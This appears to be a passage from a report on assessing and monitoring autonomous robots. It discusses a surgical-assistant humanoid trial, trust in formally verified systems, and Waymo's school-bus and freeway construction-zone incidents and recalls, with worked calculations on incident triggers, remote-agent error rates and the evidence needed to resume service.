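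*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more of that decision-making with a Unitree G1 humanoid in a simulated operating room. The robot fetched supplies such as gauze and syringes and handed them to a person playing the surgeon. Its software keeps separate records of the surgeon's progress and its own tasks. The robot may prepare for a step it predicts, but it may not begin a task that depends on the surgeon until it has evidence of the surgeon's progress. For example, if gauze is due after disinfection, the robot can fetch it early but must see or hear that disinfection is complete before handing it over.

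| Test | RoboAssist | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over one correct object | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Deliver several objects in order | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Adapt when the surgeon changes the order | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The benefit is clearest in the last row, since surgeons often change their minds. The success rates are far too low for an operating room, and none of the trials involved a real operation.

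The safety tests were smaller. In five trials where the robot's cameras could not detect the hazard, the robot responded protectively every time with an independent monitor of forces and joint movements running, but only two times in five when the researchers switched the monitor off. With so few trials, the monitor's true failure rate could be as high as 45%. The monitor responded to abnormal force in about 20 milliseconds, but by then the robot may already have touched someone. The visual check, which is supposed to act before contact, took 4.8 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 7.7 m.

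After the monitor stops the robot, the robot stays stopped until someone outside the system sends an explicit signal to resume. This feature is worth copying because it lets a surgeon deal with a patient or a trapped sleeve without wondering whether the robot will start again by itself.

Under Kernbach and colleagues' proposal, these results would count as rehearsal before stage 1. A hospital should also decide in advance which events would send a robot back a stage, such as a fall, a break in sterility or a software update that changes how it moves.

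### Proof and trust

A surgeon may refuse to work beside a robot that has passed every stage, and a patient may hurry away from one that has been mathematically proved safe. Salehi Fathabadi, in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, argues that researchers who prove systems safe and researchers who study trust have worked too separately. One of her examples is a train control system whose designers have proved that it never causes a collision under specified track conditions. Operators who do not understand its decisions may distrust and override it. This can make the railway less safe even though the proof is correct, because the proof does not cover the operators' decisions.

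Her evidence that this is widespread is weak. She cites a survey in which only 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI, but that does not show how people react to a robot with a proof of safety. The examples still make a plausible case for studying the problem.

Salehi Fathabadi proposes extending formal verification to trust. She suggests treating an action as trustworthy for a particular user and context if it is safe, predictable and understandable to that user. Developers could then check all three conditions together, which would help them find manoeuvres that are safe but confusing. But people differ, and a patient who has fallen before may distrust a robot that meets every condition. That distrust may be justified if the proof relies on an unrealistic assumption, such as that patients walk in a straight line.

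Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people must also perceive a robot as safe, which may require a considerable extra margin. In the corridor, the robot can stop within a metre, but a patient watching it approach at full speed cannot know that. Covering the last three metres before its waiting place at half speed adds three seconds per encounter, or five minutes a day over 100 encounters. This is a small delay to accept if it prevents one patient from twisting out of the way.

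Too much trust is dangerous as well. A hospital can test for both problems by asking patients what they think the robot will do if they stop beside it, then comparing their answers with what it does. It can also explain the limits of the proof in a notice: "This robot will wait until you have passed. It may not notice you coming out of a side room." Staff need their own version, because the proof holds only if they keep beds out of the corridor and the floor dry.

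## Monitoring the robot in service

A hospital has to keep monitoring a robot after approving it, because the conditions assumed in the proof will eventually stop holding, for example when someone parks a bed in the corridor or leaves the floor wet. Injuries are too rare to give a warning in time. If one in 200 rule violations injures someone, a hospital that counts only injuries still has an 88% chance (0.995²⁵) of having recorded none after 25 violations.

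### What to watch

Other signals appear sooner, though each has its own gaps:

| Signal | Example in the corridor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broken norms | The robot sets off while a patient is resting beside it | Norms that nobody wrote down |
| Near misses | The robot brakes hard within a metre of someone | People who hurried out of the way early |
| Complaints | A patient tells a nurse that the robot frightened her | Patients who are too ill or polite to complain |
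| Interventions | A nurse pushes the robot aside, or a remote operator takes over | Problems that staff work around without reporting |
| Changes in behaviour | Patients leave less room, or start using another corridor | Whether the robot caused the change |

A runtime monitor can count many norm violations. But if it relies on the same perception software that mistook a patient for a trolley, it won't record the resulting violation. The hospital also needs a source of information independent of the robot, such as staff who review a sample of overhead video each week. Cameras on school buses provided this independent information when Waymo's cars had trouble with the buses.

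### The school buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September most of its cars were using it. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down the other side, passing near children who were getting off. After a media report of the incident, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

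Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, which is a sensible norm. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. The planner had ranked getting out of the bus's way above staying stopped for it. That ranking was probably already wrong, and a change to a different part of the software exposed it. Testing the new predictions separately could have shown that they were more accurate than the old ones and still missed the problem.

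Waymo's own monitoring had also picked up a case on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October. The software fix reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after that first known case. In the meantime, the cars received 12 citations for the fault.

The Austin school district reported 19 violations to Waymo in November. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo had told the district it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the times when children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on behalf of NHTSA whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined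 the district's request, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall recorded the repair but did not change the vehicles.

### "No"

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the next well-documented violation, which had a different cause. At about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped on an undivided road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

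The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The car had stopped correctly and stayed stopped until the agent wrongly answered "No". A stopped car must stay stopped until someone or something releases it, and the software accepted the agent's answer as a release although the lights and stop arms had not changed. Correcting how the planner ranks its priorities would not fix that. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

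*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, and if any of its violations came before the August release, that release cannot have caused them.

### What the federal query found

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's software fix had been adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

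The majority is worse than earlier public figures suggested. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update. NHTSA therefore probably knows of many violations that happened later or elsewhere, or that the district did not count.

Still, the fix may have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 15 weeks, up to the beginning of March. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by a quarter, from 2.2 to 1.7. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with real numbers without the total number of incidents and their dates.

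In a reply printed by The Straits Times, Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it.

### The closed freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its trouble with roadworks began in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates up to the end of June, and later dates come from Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), Associated Press (2026) and AutoSpies.

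| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to deal with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
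| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 29 July | Passengers returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes, with no software fix ready |

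California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its order on two events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

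In the June recall, Waymo said that its cars had wrongly given priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. The wrong priority could arise when, for example, a lorry brakes sharply ahead of the car and the only free space is a coned-off lane. The software can detect the lorry and estimate the chance of hitting it. The closed lane looks empty, so the only drawback of moving into it appears to be crossing a line of cones. A planner that considers only the objects it can detect will therefore choose the closed lane, even though the cones are there because of dangers the car may be unable to detect yet, such as a worker behind a parked truck.

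Ranking closures above everything else would create a new fault, because an empty closed lane may be the best place to go if a lorry is about to hit the car from behind. A better ranking also cannot help a car that has not recognised the closure, so an assessor should determine whether each incident came from poor ranking or failed recognition. The June update was meant to correct both faults and to make the car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

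A count of injuries would miss all of these incidents, but they still did harm. Elliot Slade was in a Waymo car with his fiancée in May when it sped through a construction zone with police behind it, and he thought they were going to die. He told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that Waymo had given him three free rides, each worth up to $40, and that he wasn't sure he would use them.

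### How this fits with a low crash rate

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also gives the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both figures come from Waymo's own analyses, but an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, similarly put the crash rate in Phoenix at 76% below that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The institute warned that different reporting rules apply to crashes involving human drivers and driverless cars.

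The crash rate and the violations can both be accurate because closed lanes and stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, one of them in a closed freeway lane. An 82% reduction would leave 180. Ten of those could be in closed lanes, making Waymo's cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, without changing the overall figure. The crash data also end in June, before the autumn incidents.

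Crash rates leave out near misses and traffic violations that don't end in a crash. A CNN analysis in June found hundreds of reported incidents in which robotaxis ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo said that these incidents were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Both claims are probably right, but isolated incidents can still share a cause because every car in a fleet runs much the same software.

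Incident counts don't account for how far the cars drove. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that their crash rate per million miles was falling. For example, if the number of crashes triples while the distance quadruples, the rate falls by a quarter.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the school-bus violations had caused a collision and that the company's cars pass thousands of school buses safely every week. He said he was confident that they did better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because by the calculation used earlier for clean encounters, 25 illegal passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as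 one in nine passes.

His comparison with human drivers is more promising, but it depends on Waymo's share of the traffic that met the buses, which Waymo's statement did not give. The 23 violations in Austin came in about half a school year, which suggests 46 in a full one, or roughly 0.5% of the human total. Waymo's cars therefore did better than people only if they made up more than about 0.5% of that traffic. The district has reportedly reduced the number of human violations, which raises that threshold.

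Even if the cars did better than people, that would not excuse leaving a known fault in place, because Waymo can correct every car with one update, which a city cannot do with 10,000 drivers.

Regulators are starting to collect their own records of broken norms. Under rules that took effect in July, California police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Koopman said that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks the consequences of the notices matter more.

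### Deciding in advance when to restrict the robot

An operator should decide how to respond to incidents before any occur, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat each one as an exception. For minor faults, it can set a weekly number of cases that triggers a restriction on the robot. Suppose the corridor robot makes 700 passes a week and crowds a patient in one pass out of 1,000, or 0.7 times a week on average, and the hospital has accepted this rate. If the cases are independent, a trigger of three would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or about once every seven months. If an update makes the fault five times as common, there is a 68% chance of reaching the trigger in the first week and a 90% chance of reaching it in at least one of the first two weeks. A trigger of four would cause fewer false alarms but would take longer to detect the change.

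One dangerous fault should be enough reason to suspend the affected operation. If Waymo had suspended freeway driving after the incident on 11 April, it would have avoided the five on 19 April. If it had done so after the first closed-lane incident of the autumn, it could have avoided up to ten more, including three that happened after the events that led to California's order. This assumes that Waymo detected each incident immediately, which is a reason to monitor closely for them.

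The operator should restrict the robot's operation first and look for the cause afterwards, as Waymo did in May when it restricted freeway driving within a day.

Restricting robots can lead to deaths. If robotaxis really do have 82% fewer injury crashes, taking them off the road moves passengers into more dangerous cars. This is a good argument against shutting down a whole fleet over a fault that affects only a few situations, but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the road for a few hours on school days. Waymo refused, and more violations followed. A hospital could keep the robot out of one corridor during visiting hours and let it work elsewhere.

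### Testing the fix

A fix should first pass the cases that prompted it. Developers can reconstruct the Atlanta encounter and check that the car stays stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm is folded away. But Waymo's incidents kept differing from earlier ones. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at closed ramps, in May they drove between cones, and in November one tried to pass a moving police roadblock. In Austin on 12 January, the car faced the bus from across a wide road while other vehicles drove past, and a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer.

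Testers should therefore vary one thing at a time. For the school bus, they could change:

- the direction the car comes from, and the number of lanes between it and the bus;
- whether the lights, the stop arm or both are active;
- whether other drivers wait or go past;
- whether the car is blocking the bus, or an ambulance behind it;
- whether the remote agent answers correctly, wrongly or not at all.

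The ambulance matters because the faulty feature had a legitimate purpose. A fix that keeps the car still whenever a school bus is in view would pass most of the other tests but could delay an ambulance. Testers should also keep some variations secret from the developers.

### Checking the remote helpers

Remote agents can do things a car cannot. One called 911 after the Santa Monica collision, according to the NTSB. But the software has to treat an agent's answer as further evidence and weigh it against what the car has already detected.

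Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that it has stopped for a bus with active signals, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.16

The car would be wrong to go nearly one time in six. If a second agent also answers "No", that chance falls to about 0.4%, provided the two agents' errors are independent. Two agents looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

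A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past a child, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait a little longer than necessary. The software should therefore accept a "Yes" from one agent but require more before acting on a "No", such as a second opinion and a new image in which the stop arm is folded away.

Operators can measure how often agents are wrong by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' ordinary work. If a team judges 300 recorded scenes of active buses without a mistake, its error rate on such scenes is probably below 1%. The test should use the same video quality, time pressure and number of waiting cars as real work. California's new rules require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. A fast answer can still be wrong, so an assessor should ask for both response times and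 error rates.

A hospital's remote operator may be watching ten robots at once. If a robot in the corridor asks "Has the patient finished passing?", the operator needs to see the last half minute of video as well as the current picture, because the patient may only have stopped to rest.

### The evidence needed to resume

California will lift its order when Waymo shows that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has given no timetable and has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle correctly.

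A number would make the decision easier to defend. Suppose cars had been entering one closed lane in every 200 they met. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had made these entries ten times rarer, the cars would have to meet about 6,000 closures without entering any. At 100 closures a night, with a trained driver ready to take over, this would take 60 nights. In June, nine days passed between the first software updates and the return to freeways. At the same invented rate, the cars would meet 900 closures in nine days. Entering none of them would show only that the cars enter fewer than one in 300. Waymo also relied on simulation and other tests, and it waited another month before carrying passengers on freeways.

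Before the corridor robot starts work, its operator could write the conditions for resuming service into the safety case. These might include an explanation for every incident, a pass on the original cases and the secret variations, and a fixed number of supervised encounters. Someone other than the developer should check the results, and the robot should return to one corridor before the others. For the first few weeks after it returns, the operator should restrict it again if the fault repeats even once, because a repeat would mean the developer had misunderstood the cause or only partly fixed it.
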